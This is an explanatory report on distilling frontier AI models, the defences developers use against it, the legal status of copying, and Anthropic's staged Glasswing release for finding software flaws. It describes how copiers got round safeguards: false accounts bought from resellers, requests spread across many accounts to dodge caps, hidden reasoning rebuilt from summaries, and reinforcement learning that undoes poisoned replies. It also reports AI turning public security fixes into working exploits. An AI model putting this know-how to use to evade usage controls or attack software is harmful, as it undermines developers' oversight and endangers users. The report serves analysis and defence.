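Published experiments suggest that the first examples help most. *s1* (Muennighoff and colleagues, 2025) trained a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters on full solutions written by Google's Gemini, which still showed its reasoning at the time. Before this training, the Qwen model solved 8 of 30 problems from the AIME, an American mathematics contest. Training on a thousand carefully chosen examples raised that to 15, a thousand random ones to 11, and the full set of 59,000 to 16. With only 30 problems, a difference of one is meaningless and a difference of four could be luck, but the extra 58,000 examples clearly did not improve the model much.

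DeepSeek ran a much larger version in January 2025. It trained another 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 800,000 examples, mostly solutions from its own R1, and the student scored 72.6% on the same contest, or about 22 problems out of 30. The first thousand examples in one experiment therefore added about as many correct answers as 800 times more data did in the other. This comparison is rough because the teachers and the starting models differed. If it holds, ten times more data would add two or three correct answers out of 30, and collecting for seven days instead of three would add about one.

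If other skills can be copied as easily as contest mathematics, shortening a window from seven days to three barely protects them. But mathematics may be unusually easy to copy, because the student model has already been trained on a great deal of it and mainly needs to learn to work through problems at length. Long agentic tasks involve more varied situations and probably need more examples.

Training on more copied text can't easily give a student knowledge that it lacks. In 2023, Gudibande and colleagues at Berkeley trained models of up to 13 billion parameters to imitate ChatGPT. Increasing the training text from 25 million to 150 million tokens brought essentially no improvement. Human raters liked the students' answers, which sounded convincing, but the students remained much weaker than ChatGPT on subjects that the copied text didn't cover well. Starting with a better student helped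 more than collecting more text.

*Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning on Safeguarded Outputs* (2026) reports larger gains with more data and stronger teachers, but much smaller gains when the examples come from a related subject instead of the one tested. Anthropic says its own research found gains in dangerous subjects that hardly appeared in the collected exchanges. Both can be right, since the paper also found some gains from related subjects, but Anthropic gave no figures.

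The strongest model isn't always the best teacher. OpenThoughts, a public project that tested many ways of preparing reasoning data in 2025, trained better student models on replies from QwQ-32B than on replies from the larger and stronger DeepSeek R1. Lambert reports that teams behind open models have struggled to switch to stronger teachers, and that researchers have seen training on some teachers' replies make a student worse. Someone who has a few days' access to the strongest model may therefore spend weeks working out how to use its replies.

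Style and working habits transfer easily from one model to another. Lambert thinks some Chinese models identify themselves as Claude because they were trained on Claude's text. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) describes text from frontier models as a fantastic and fairly economical way to get a student model started on reasoning. The gain is probably largest in fields that are new to the student model. Lambert's example is CritPt, a test of research-level physics on which American models are far ahead.

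After distillation, a developer still has to filter data and run a great deal of reinforcement learning on the student model's own attempts. Distillation also copies safeguards poorly. A student can learn to write code from Claude's replies without learning which requests to refuse, and it doesn't get the classifiers that screen Claude's traffic.

### After access ends

A copier can reuse the same replies. According to Anthropic, Alibaba used the replies it collected to help train three successive versions of its Qwen models. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation based on more than 300 Chinese documents, quotes a former Alibaba engineer on the appeal of reusing the results of an expensive query. The investigation also describes a 2024 project at Shanghai Jiao Tong University that selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated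 them and ended up with 10,750 bilingual training examples. At the prices and lengths in the main example, 5,000 answers would cost $1,100.

Anthropic says the Chinese company SenseTime bought records of other people's conversations with Claude. So a company that missed a three-day window could still train on the model's replies if someone else had saved and sold them.

A model's outputs can remain useful for a long time. In February 2026, researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the delivery company Meituan described training a small model on plans written by GPT-4o, then almost two years old. GPT-4o was good enough because it only had to be better than the small model at one particular task.

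But once access ends, the copier can't ask follow-up questions. If the student model keeps making a certain mistake in week three, the copier can't use the teacher model to generate 10,000 examples of how to avoid it. The copier also can't use it to replace faulty replies or grade new ones. A copier who expects a short window would do best to collect replies on many subjects from the start, which wastes some money but leaves fewer gaps. The collection also loses value as other public models catch up. Lambert expected Claude Opus 4.6 to lose its lead in agentic work this way within months.

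### A core strategy or a shortcut

In a September 2026 advisory, US agencies called distillation the core of the accused companies' strategy, "not merely a supplement". A US official told Reuters that the US government sees industrial-scale distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Anthropic wrote in February that the apparent rapid progress of Chinese laboratories depends "in significant part on capabilities extracted from American models".

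The agencies base their conclusion on the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, which show that the companies wanted the data but not how much it improved their models. The advisory lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, about seven months after R1. DeepSeek could have used GPT-5 for later versions of V3, but the advisory doesn't separate those from R1, so it is weak evidence about what made R1 good.

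Chinese officials have defended distillation as a standard technique. At talks in Chengdu in July, they said they were open to acting against real theft of intellectual property but made no concrete commitments, according to AsiaOne. China dismissed the September accusations within a day (ABC News, *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*, 2026), and its commerce ministry called them "groundless and legally unsound" (EconoTimes, *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation*, 2026). Two people who know how Chinese developers work told Reuters that distillation was one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

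Lambert is the best-known American sceptic. In February, he judged DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges too few to matter. For Moonshot and MiniMax, he estimated 150 to 400 billion tokens, assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, and said this could meaningfully improve a model. The open Olmo 3 model, which he worked on, used 20 billion tokens at the same stage of training. He still didn't think copying was a crucial factor for the Chinese companies.

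Newer figures undercut the first part of that argument. Anthropic's September count for DeepSeek is about 80 times higher than the February one and covers only two weeks. His other argument is stronger. As developers do more reinforcement learning, copied text accounts for a smaller share of the final result, and student models have to generate most of the reinforcement learning data themselves. The copier's own chips and engineers therefore matter more, regardless of what it collects.

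Lambert (2026), in *6 months to live for open models*, also called the campaign against distillation regulatory capture, arguing that a ban on Chinese models would help Anthropic's business. He complained that the company had shared minimal technical evidence. Lambert builds open models and so has an opposing interest, but his complaint about evidence is fair. Anthropic says it has measured significant gains from fewer exchanges than the distillation campaigns collected. If it published those measurements, other researchers could test them.

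Some commentators expect Chinese developers to manage without replies from American models. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that losing these replies would be a temporary setback, and would hurt independent laboratories most because large technology companies have plenty of data from their own products. It also expects delayed or restricted releases of American models to change little. However, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, argued in Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) that distilled models' abilities may not hold up over time as developers get better at detecting distillation.

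A student model can overtake its teacher, despite another common claim that it never can. Lambert gives the example of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, which was at one time ahead of the larger Opus. He attributes much of that lead to good distillation from internal versions of Opus. A copier outside the company has a harder job, but it won't necessarily stay behind if it combines several teachers and does its own reinforcement learning.

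The clearest test would be to train two copies of the same model, one with the collected exchanges and one without. DeepSeek did something close to this in 2025 with its 32-billion-parameter student, which scored 72.6% on the mathematics contest after learning from R1's solutions and 47% after reinforcement learning alone. The effect was very large, but the student was small and the teacher's full reasoning was visible. Nobody has published the same comparison for a frontier model trained on replies from a closed one. It is reasonable to believe that distillation saves Chinese developers time and money, but the public evidence so far does not support calling it "core".

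### Is it theft?

No US law specifically prohibits distillation. Elon Musk testified in a lawsuit against OpenAI that his company xAI had done at least some distillation of OpenAI's models, and that AI companies generally distill one another's models. OpenAI's and Anthropic's contracts restrict the use of their models' replies to build competitors, but breaking a contract isn't normally theft.

*Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026) examines other possible legal protections. Copyright protects software code, which distillers don't copy, and it protects a model's replies only if a person contributed enough to them. Patents cover particular inventions, and a distiller can imitate a model's answers without using the patented method behind them. Trade secret law is more promising for developers, but it protects only information that its owner makes reasonable efforts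 to keep secret, and anyone with an account can get an ordinary reply.

Copying public information in bulk might still support a trade secret claim. In *Compulife Software v. Newman*, a US appeals court let such a claim go forward against people accused of copying insurance quotes in bulk from a public website. Each quote was public, but together they reproduced a large part of a private database. Sokhansanj considers this case the outer limit for such claims and thinks distillation falls outside it, partly because the case also involved copied code.

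He said the case would be different if distillers could obtain a model's full hidden reasoning, but he saw no evidence of that in July. Two months later, Anthropic reported that several companies had done this. Anthropic hides that reasoning, which is the kind of effort trade secret law requires. No court has ruled on the question, but the theft argument is considerably stronger for hidden reasoning than for ordinary replies.

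A copier may be easier to prosecute for how it gained access to a model than for what it does with the text it collects. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, punishes unauthorised access to computers. Since the Supreme Court's 2021 ruling in *Van Buren v. United States*, using permitted access for a forbidden purpose generally does not violate the Act. Returning under a false identity after the developer has closed an account could violate it. An appeals court has upheld convictions of people who entered other people's credentials on a public state website to reach protected records.

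If Anthropic's account is right, Moonshot and DeepSeek sent their customers' requests to a foreign competitor, almost certainly without telling the customers. The requests included working passwords and internal company documents. Anthropic thinks this probably broke privacy laws and the companies' own terms of service.

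## What developers do to limit copying

A lawsuit over copying takes far longer than a public window of a few days, so developers rely mostly on their own controls. Contracts still help a little, because a ban on training competing models gives developers grounds to close an account at once. But the ban mainly restrains people who were never going to copy a frontier model at scale. Start-ups that obey it give up a cheap source of training data, while companies beyond the reach of US courts risk little by ignoring it. Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, quotes Anthropic's reason for enforcing its terms through safeguards rather than relying on the terms themselves, which is that doing so "avoids accelerating the actors most willing to violate these terms".

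### Identity checks and regional limits

Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China or to the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies. After the campaigns it reported in February, it also tightened its checks on education accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes that copiers most often used to open false accounts. Students, researchers and small companies now have to prove more about themselves, and the sales restriction also excludes honest users in China.

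Companies that copy models have got around these limits by buying access from resellers that run false accounts in bulk, in one case more than 20,000 at once. Stricter checks may work better, partly because a small number of known customers is much easier to monitor. Anthropic has seen no attempt to distill its Mythos models, which it offered only to vetted organisations.

In a short window, account checks help only if the developer finishes them before launch. If approval takes three working days, an honest new customer loses almost half of a seven-day window and all of a three-day one, while a copier who prepared accounts in advance loses no time. The developer would therefore have to check existing accounts too.

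### Caps on volume

A cap on requests per account works as soon as a model is available, and developers don't have to identify copiers first. But copiers can get around it by spreading their requests over many accounts. The campaigns reported in February averaged only about 670 exchanges per account, roughly what an ordinary programmer would use on 13 coding tasks of 50 steps each.

Suppose someone trying to copy a model wants 13 million exchanges with it in seven days, and a tester with one account wants to ask it 3,000 short questions, enough for a good chance of catching a fault that appears in one of every thousand answers.

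| Daily cap per account | Accounts the copier needs | Time the tester needs |
|---|---|---|
| 48,000 exchanges | 39 | 1.5 hours |
| 1,000 exchanges | About 1,860 | 3 days |
| 100 exchanges | About 18,600 | 30 days |

The lowest cap prevents the tester from finishing within a seven-day window, but a single reseller of the size Anthropic described could still give the copier enough access. Caps and identity checks work better together, because a cap forces a copier to use more accounts and an identity check makes each account more expensive. A developer could also set a low cap for new accounts and a higher one for testers it already knows.

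### Hiding the reasoning

Developers can also withhold the text most useful for training a student model. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic has by default returned only a summary of its models' reasoning since Claude Opus 4. With Fable 5, it also began shortening some of the remarks a model makes between tool calls, such as a note about which file to open. A small model, Haiku 4.5, replaces any such remark of 50 to 500 tokens with a shorter paraphrase.

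Anthropic tested its defences against copying by training base models, which have learned only to continue text, on transcripts of real use. The defences clearly reduced how much these models improved at agentic coding and hacking, but the results in biology were mixed. Anthropic described the defences as "not yet highly robust" against attempts to get round them.

For a few days after Fable 5's launch, a bug also weakened the rewriting on one of the services offering it, so that service may have had little of this protection before the June shutdown. A developer can usually repair a faulty defence in the first week, but if the model is available only briefly, most of the copying may already have happened by then.

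Honest users lose information too. In *Fable 5 as an agent*, developers building on the model report that its remarks had been reworded before reaching them. They found the explanation in Amazon's user guide, not in Anthropic's own documentation. The rewording applied to everyone, with no way to opt out, and only the text at the end of a turn was sure to be in the model's own words. Anyone investigating why an agent went wrong halfway through a task therefore has to rely on a weaker model's paraphrase. thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, accepts this loss as a tradeoff for preventing distillation.

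### Replies that train a student badly

In principle, a developer could keep its model's replies readable but make them poor training material. *Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani, Trockman and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to do this by changing how the developer's model picks each token. The developer needs a task to protect, such as solving mathematics problems, and a small proxy model to stand in for the copier's model, because it can't know which model a copier will train.

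Let ℓ be the proxy's loss on the task, so that a higher ℓ means worse performance. The developer calculates g, the direction in which a small change to the proxy's weights raises ℓ fastest. It then keeps two copies of the proxy: the original, and one whose weights it has moved a tiny distance ε along g, which makes that copy slightly worse at the task. Before the teacher writes each token, the developer compares the probabilities that the two copies give to every candidate v:

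Δ(v) = [ln p_worse(v) − ln p_original(v)] / ε

If Δ(v) is positive, the worse copy assigns the token a higher probability than the original does. Training a student on that token makes the student more likely to use it and also tends to move the student's weights in the harmful direction. For a very small training step, the rise in the proxy's loss is proportional to Δ(v). The developer can therefore compare the two models instead of simulating a training step and a test for every token in the vocabulary, which would be much slower.

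The teacher then picks its next token with probability

p(v) ∝ exp[ln p_teacher(v)/τ + λΔ(v)]

τ is the temperature, which controls how random the choice is, and λ sets the strength of the alteration. At λ = 0 the teacher's output is unaltered. Suppose that, at a temperature of 1, the next word would be "so" with probability 60% or "hence" with probability 40%. If λΔ is 0 for "so" and 0.5 for "hence", their scores become 0.6 and 0.4 × e^0.5 ≈ 0.66, and the probability of "hence" rises to 52%. A nonsense word with a one-in-a-million chance would stay about as rare with the same λΔ of 0.5, so the text remains readable.

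Savani and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter teacher from DeepSeek, a Qwen model as the proxy and a Llama model as the student. The damage carried over from the proxy to the student even though different companies made them. Students trained on the teacher's replies ended up worse than if they had not copied it at all, while the teacher still solved 70% of the test problems. Just making the teacher's choices more random did the same damage only when its accuracy fell to 20%.

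Keeping 70% is much better than keeping 20%, but losing 30% is still a lot. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) puts the trade-off at a 20% loss of accuracy for the teacher in return for about a 40% loss for the student. Few customers would pay for a frontier model made that much worse, especially if a rival sold an unaltered one.

*Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) calls the method greedy because it makes each reply as harmful as possible by itself, without planning across the whole collection that a student model will train on. A developer that answers customers one at a time can hardly plan that way, since it doesn't know which replies a copier will keep.

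### What reinforcement learning undoes

Savani and colleagues tested their students straight after distillation, but a serious copier would continue with reinforcement learning. Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) added that step in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*. They altered the teacher's replies at three strengths, which reduced the teacher's accuracy by 10%, 30% and 86%. After distillation, the students trained on altered replies did worse than one trained on normal replies. After reinforcement learning, the students from the two milder settings had almost caught up and did better than a model that had skipped distillation. Only the strongest setting did lasting damage, but it also made the teacher hardly worth copying.

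Their explanation is that distillation lets a student model solve more problems at least once in many attempts, and reinforcement learning then makes those occasional successes reliable. Altered replies can lower the student's score on the first attempt without removing the occasional successes.

Summaries had the same weakness. A weak model rebuilt the reasoning from summaries and final answers, and a student model trained on that reconstruction eventually did about as well as one trained on the full reasoning. This held for replies from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5 mini. The result also casts doubt on Anthropic's measurements, which stopped before any reinforcement learning, as Javaheri and colleagues note.

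All these experiments involved mathematics, and none of the student models trained with reinforcement learning had more than 3 billion parameters, about a thousandth the size of the largest Chinese models. The defences could hold up better on long agentic tasks, where a summary may leave out more of what matters, although Javaheri and colleagues expect similar results there. They still see some value in summaries, which give the copier extra work and prevent a model's reasoning from leaking things like passwords.

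A short window adds no protection against this kind of repair, because the copier does the reinforcement learning on its own machines and can continue for months after access has ended.

### Looking for copiers in the traffic

A distillation classifier classifies requests by their content, such as a demand that the model write out its full reasoning. Fable 5 had one from launch, with Opus 4.8 as the fallback. Such a classifier suits a short window because the developer can train it beforehand, but copiers are hard to tell from other users. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* (2026) lists the usual ways of extracting reasoning and notes that each also has harmless uses. For example, many researchers ask a strong model to grade another model's answers and explain the marks.

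Copiers are also rare, which makes false alarms a bigger problem. Suppose a million accounts use a new model and 1,000 of them belong to copiers. A classifier that catches 90% of the copiers and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else will flag 900 copiers and 9,990 honest accounts. Only about one flagged account in 12 belongs to a copier. At that error rate, it is tolerable to give flagged accounts weaker answers but not to ban them.

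The clearest example of a filter limiting copying is the one that led Zhipu to abandon its attempt to copy Fable 5's hacking skills. Anthropic had built that filter to stop attackers, not copiers. Javaheri and colleagues think blocking a narrow, dangerous subject is a sensible trade-off. They doubt that developers can do the same for general reasoning, because a mathematician and a copier may ask for the same proof.

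Developers can learn more by comparing accounts. Anthropic found that DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent identical patterns of requests at coordinated times. A single request to act as an expert data analyst is not suspicious, but tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of accounts are hard to explain as ordinary use. Anthropic discovered MiniMax's campaign this way while it was still running. However, Javaheri and colleagues conclude from the published reports that this kind of detection mostly works after the fact.

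In a short window, detecting copying after the fact comes too late to prevent much of it. In its risk report, Anthropic counts a distillation attack as successful if the copier gets roughly 10,000 transcripts or more and the model trained on them improves noticeably in a high-risk skill. A copier collecting 13 million exchanges a week would get 10,000 transcripts in about eight minutes if each were a single exchange, or in about six and a half hours if each were a 50-step task. Detection that takes weeks can still show who did the copying and give the developer a list of accounts to block before its next launch.

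Smaller collections may never stand out. *Fable-5 SFT*, a training set on Hugging Face, contains 4,659 exchanges with Fable 5, less than half of Anthropic's threshold. In one earlier experiment, a thousand well-chosen examples were enough to improve a student model's mathematics.

Companies can save time by warning one another. Anthropic passes technical signs of copying to other developers, cloud providers and the authorities, and some of those partners had seen the same actors on their own systems. If one company has already spent weeks linking certain payment details to a copier, another can block those details from the first hour its model is available. Mistakes also spread this way, so a researcher wrongly banned by one company could lose access to several models at once.

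The US government has encouraged this exchange of warnings. The White House promised in a memo to alert companies to foreign campaigns and let them coordinate their defences, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology*. A commentary in Lawfare called the promised actions underwhelming. In September, the acting director of CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, urged AI companies to take "immediate steps" to protect their platforms, according to MeriTalk. These efforts have not yet produced a public count of the campaigns stopped by shared warnings.

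### When testers look like copiers

A benchmark run consists of many similar automated requests aimed at one skill, which is close to how Anthropic describes a distillation campaign. A tester who uses the model to grade answers looks even more like a copier. Usage caps slow testers down, summaries of the model's reasoning hide evidence of cheating, and a classifier may send some of the questions to another model.

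A short availability window makes these problems worse, as Fable 5's hidden safeguard against frontier AI development shows. Researchers objected strongly to the safeguard. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group Fast.ai, argued that a company worried about AI speeding up its own development should stop using its best model for that work and let everyone else have it, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic reversed the policy within 48 hours, according to thezvi, which is fast for a company but was up to two-thirds of the time Fable 5 was available before the June shutdown.

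Existing exemptions for researchers cover filters other than distillation screening. Heloir Yan's *What Anthropic Didn't Say About Fable 5 and Mythos 5* describes one programme that lifts the hacking filter and another that lifts the biology filter. Neither lifts every safeguard. No developer appears to have published a scheme that exempts evaluators from distillation screening or gives them a model's full reasoning. METR could read GPT-5.6 Sol's raw reasoning, but only through a private arrangement with OpenAI before launch.

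Developers have reason to be careful, because research and education accounts are among those that copiers abuse most often. They could limit the risk by registering evaluators before launch, each with a named organisation, an agreed number of requests and a promise not to train on the replies. Twenty testers with 5,000 exchanges each would receive 100,000, less than 1% of what MiniMax collected. If one of them were a copier, it would get about as much as anyone can already download from Hugging Face. That risk seems worth taking to have independent results from the first day.

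### Moonshot finds new teachers

In late November 2026, Reuters reported that Moonshot had begun distilling Google's and Meta's models because OpenAI's and Anthropic's had become harder to copy. A person familiar with Moonshot said that safeguards had slowed its work and that the latest Google and Meta releases were attractive substitutes (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*). Two months earlier, OpenAI had accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*).

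Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model of about 3 trillion parameters, in November but missed that date. One source blamed the delay partly on better safeguards against distillation, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

This is the best public evidence that OpenAI's and Anthropic's defences have some effect, since a copier has little reason to switch teacher models if the old one is still easy to use. It also bears on the dispute over how much distillation matters. In July, researchers had pointed to a lack of evidence that Moonshot built Kimi K3 by copying (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*). If losing Claude and GPT slowed Moonshot, it was presumably gaining something from them, though this doesn't show how much of K3 came from copying.

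The evidence is limited because it comes from a few anonymous people, and a company running late may prefer to blame someone else. A US rule that took effect on 19 November also restricts Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in overseas data centres. Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses that computing power entirely, which is a separate problem from losing access to a model whose outputs it can train on. Zhipu still released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, that same week.

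Other Chinese developers seem to have made the same move as Moonshot. The Information's *Google’s Gemini Becomes Hottest Distillation Target in China After Rivals Crack Down* reports that many are now turning to Google's latest models. Google has begun banning suspicious accounts and is preparing further measures, according to Faisal's *Chinese AI Firms Are Now Distilling Google's Gemini 4* (2026).

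When only some developers restrict copying, a copier who loses access to the best model can copy the next best. A developer's defences therefore protect roughly its model's lead over the best one that is still easy to copy. If Claude is months ahead of Gemini at long coding tasks, and Gemini is still easy to copy, Anthropic's defences protect that lead. On tasks where the two are equal, the defences mostly cause the copier to switch to Gemini.

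Closing a model after a seven-day window stops copiers from collecting more of its replies, but if a similar model stays on sale, they lose only what the closed model did better. Google now has to pay for defences partly because its rivals improved theirs. If every leading developer improves its defences, copiers will have fewer models they can easily copy and may try other methods. Anthropic warns in its risk report that each route it closes makes stealing the weights more attractive, and a thief who had the weights would not need to distill the model.

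## Limited release first, wider release later

A staged release starts with the restricted period, unlike a short public window. With GPT-2, the worry was fake news and spam. In 2026, the main fear was hacking, because the best models had become good at finding software flaws and writing exploits, which are programs that use a flaw to break into a computer.

### Why a slower launch might reduce harm

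If a bank gets a model first and uses it to fix a security flaw in its software, a thief who gets the model later can't exploit that flaw. Anthropic followed this reasoning with Claude Mythos Preview, which it announced on 7 April 2026 but withheld from commercial release (Chmura, 2026, *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*). Through Project Glasswing, it gave access to about 50 partners that build or maintain widely used software.

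A small first group also limits the damage from a weak safeguard. If one of 50 known organisations gets round a filter, the developer can ask how it happened, repair the filter and search the other 49 accounts for the same method. But approved security teams are poor testers of filters. Many work with the filters off, and they have no reason to look for ways round them when the model already does what they ask. Anthropic's partners could teach the company a lot about what Mythos Preview could do, but much less about how well filters would work if members of the public tried to get round them.

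The developer can also stop between steps, while few customers depend on the model. It has to be willing to stop, which gets harder once a rival has launched something similar. A clear condition for continuing also helps. On 22 May, Anthropic wrote in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that general release depended on "far stronger safeguards" and that no company, itself included, yet had safeguards strong enough. It launched Fable 5 to the public 18 days later. Anthropic may have been close to finishing the new filters in May, but it hadn't specified how strong they had to be, so outsiders couldn't check whether it had met its condition.

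### Working out the head start

A head start is long enough only if defenders finish their repairs before it runs out. The time they have to spare is

H = T − (a + r + u)

Here T is the time from the first approved user's access until attackers have an equivalent model, and a is the wait before a defender gets access or hears about a flaw from someone who has it. The time needed to find and repair the flaw is r, and the time users take to install the repair is u. If H is negative, attackers can exploit the flaw for |H| days.

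Attackers can get an equivalent model by stealing the restricted one, bypassing the filters on a public version, or downloading a similar model whose weights are public. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, written for Anthropic, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) said that models with similar abilities to Mythos Preview "have now arrived". Their example was GLM-5.3, which Zhipu announced on 14 August, with plans to publish the weights about two weeks later. That would make T about 140 days.

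The table compares two imaginary defenders, a software company in the first approved group and a volunteer project outside it. The volunteer project has to wait until someone with access reports a flaw.

| Days | Company in the first group | Volunteer project outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for access or a report (a) | 7 | 60 |
| Find and repair (r) | 44 | 75 |
| Users install the repair (u) | 30 | 60 |
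| Total | 81 | 195 |
| Time to spare if T = 140 | 59 | −55 |
| Time to spare if T = 210 | 129 | 15 |
| Time to spare if T = 63 | −18 | −132 |

The company's 44 days include 30 for the search and 14 for the repair, the average Anthropic gave for serious flaws found by Mythos Preview. With 140 days, the company finishes almost two months early, but the project's users remain exposed for almost two months.

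Even so, the staged release helps the volunteer project. If attackers and defenders had all received the model on the same day, the project's users would have been exposed for the 135 days needed to make and install the repair. The early reports cut that exposure to 55 days.

The last row shows how much depends on filters once a developer widens access. Fable 5 came out 63 days after Mythos Preview. If attackers had found a reliable way around all of Fable 5's hacking filters on the day it came out, even the company in the first group would have been 18 days late.

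Repairs can also help attackers. Open-source projects often publish corrected code before users receive the update, and attackers can study the correction to find the flaw. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, tested this with GLM-5.3, which produced working attacks on six successive releases of the Firefox browser, the fastest in 12 hours, at a computing cost of about $1,000 each. Similar attempts on Google's Chrome failed. Ament and colleagues advise software makers to keep security fixes private until they are ready to ship. For the calculation, a repair on a developer's server therefore isn't enough, and u may be the most dangerous part of the period.

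### What Project Glasswing found and repaired

Glasswing has two parts. Partners use the model on their own software, and Anthropic uses it on open-source projects that other people maintain.

The partners' results are impressive but hard to check. Anthropic says they found more than 10,000 flaws rated high or critical in the first weeks. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of internet traffic, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them rated high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6. The security company Palo Alto Networks issued a release with more than five times its usual number of patches. But Anthropic didn't say how many flaws the partners had fixed in total, and it withheld most details so that attackers couldn't use them.

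Mythos Preview first lists possible flaws in open-source software. Outside security firms try to reproduce these, judge how serious they are and report them to the maintainers, who must design and publish repairs. Anthropic sends some findings to maintainers without this check. One confirmed flaw was in wolfSSL, a cryptography library used by billions of devices. It would have let an attacker forge certificates and run a fake bank website that looked genuine to visitors. The maintainers have since repaired it.

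Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, recorded the totals for reported and repaired flaws on 22 May. By 2 November, Anthropic (2026) had much larger ones:

| Open-source flaws | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
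| Known to be repaired | 97 | 629 |
| Repaired as a share of reported | 6% | 12% |

The share of repaired flaws doubled, but the number of reported flaws still awaiting repair tripled, from about 1,500 to 4,458. Over those 164 days, Anthropic added about 21 reports a day, while maintainers completed about three repairs a day. At that pace, maintainers would need almost four years to clear the November backlog, even with no new reports. Anthropic doesn't hear about every repair, so the real backlog is probably smaller. The backlog also includes minor flaws, and some of the unchecked reports are presumably wrong.

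This also casts doubt on the two-week average for repairs. Maintainers had repaired only 75 of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported by 22 May. If the average covers only repaired flaws, as seems likely, it leaves out the ones taking longest. Many reports were also recent. Finders conventionally give maintainers 90 days before publishing a flaw, and that period had not yet ended.

Too few people are available to review and repair the flaws. Outside firms had reviewed only 6,376 of the possible flaws by November, about one in six, and confirmed 94% of those as real. Some maintainers had already asked Anthropic in May to slow down because they needed more time to design repairs. They were also dealing with many poor bug reports written with other AI tools. Giving more people access to Mythos Preview would have lengthened the list of flaws without necessarily speeding up the repairs.

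Companies repairing their own code were much faster. Claude Security, a tool Anthropic sells to businesses, helped customers patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in its first three weeks. It ran on Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model already on general sale. For many organisations, having staff who could change the code probably mattered more than having the strongest model.

Independent readers of Anthropic's figures have found problems. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compared the company's dashboard with its detailed ledger when the project was almost five months old. The dashboard showed 421 repairs, but the ledger showed only 202. Among flaws that both Claude and a maintainer had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Garrity's employer, VulnCheck, sells data on software flaws, but anyone can make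 the same comparison. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Bruce Schneier was blunter about the May figures, complaining that almost nothing had been repaired and that Anthropic was asking people to trust data it wouldn't release.

For each finding, Anthropic publishes a hash, a short code computed from the full report that changes completely if anyone alters a word. When Anthropic later releases the report, readers can use the hash to confirm that the text is the same, but they can't use it to tell whether the flaw was serious. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the November totals for reports were lower than October's because the company had found duplicates and stopped counting them.

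Glasswing gave some defenders useful time, and Firefox users are safer without those 271 vulnerabilities. But thousands of reported open-source flaws were still unfixed in November, about two months after GLM-5.3's weights were due for release. If GLM-5.3 is good enough to find and exploit those flaws, the head start was too short for them.

### How far behind open-weight models are

How GLM-5.3 compares with Claude Mythos 5 depends on the benchmark. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that in Zhipu's own tests, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on finding flaws, just ahead of Mythos 5. On writing exploits it scored 54.4%, more than double its predecessor's score but far behind Mythos 5's 78%.

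*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, Epoch AI, October 2026) puts GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. If that means six to seven months before its August release, GLM-5.3 matches the closed models of January or February, which came out before Mythos Preview. An open equivalent of Mythos Preview would then be due in October or November, and T would be at least 180 days instead of 140. Anthropic's researchers compared the models on a broad ability, building a complete attack without help, and two models can both have that ability without being equally good at it. For that reason, and because Anthropic competes with Zhipu, Epoch's measurement deserves more weight.

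The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had tested the previous generation of open models in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* and found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro were four to seven months behind the frontier, compared with six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. The four-month figure comes from 70 short tasks, on which GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best models from four months earlier. The seven-month figure comes from a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take an expert about 20 hours, in which GLM-5.2 got as far as a model released almost seven months before it. An open model may be able to carry out the individual techniques but fail to complete a long operation.

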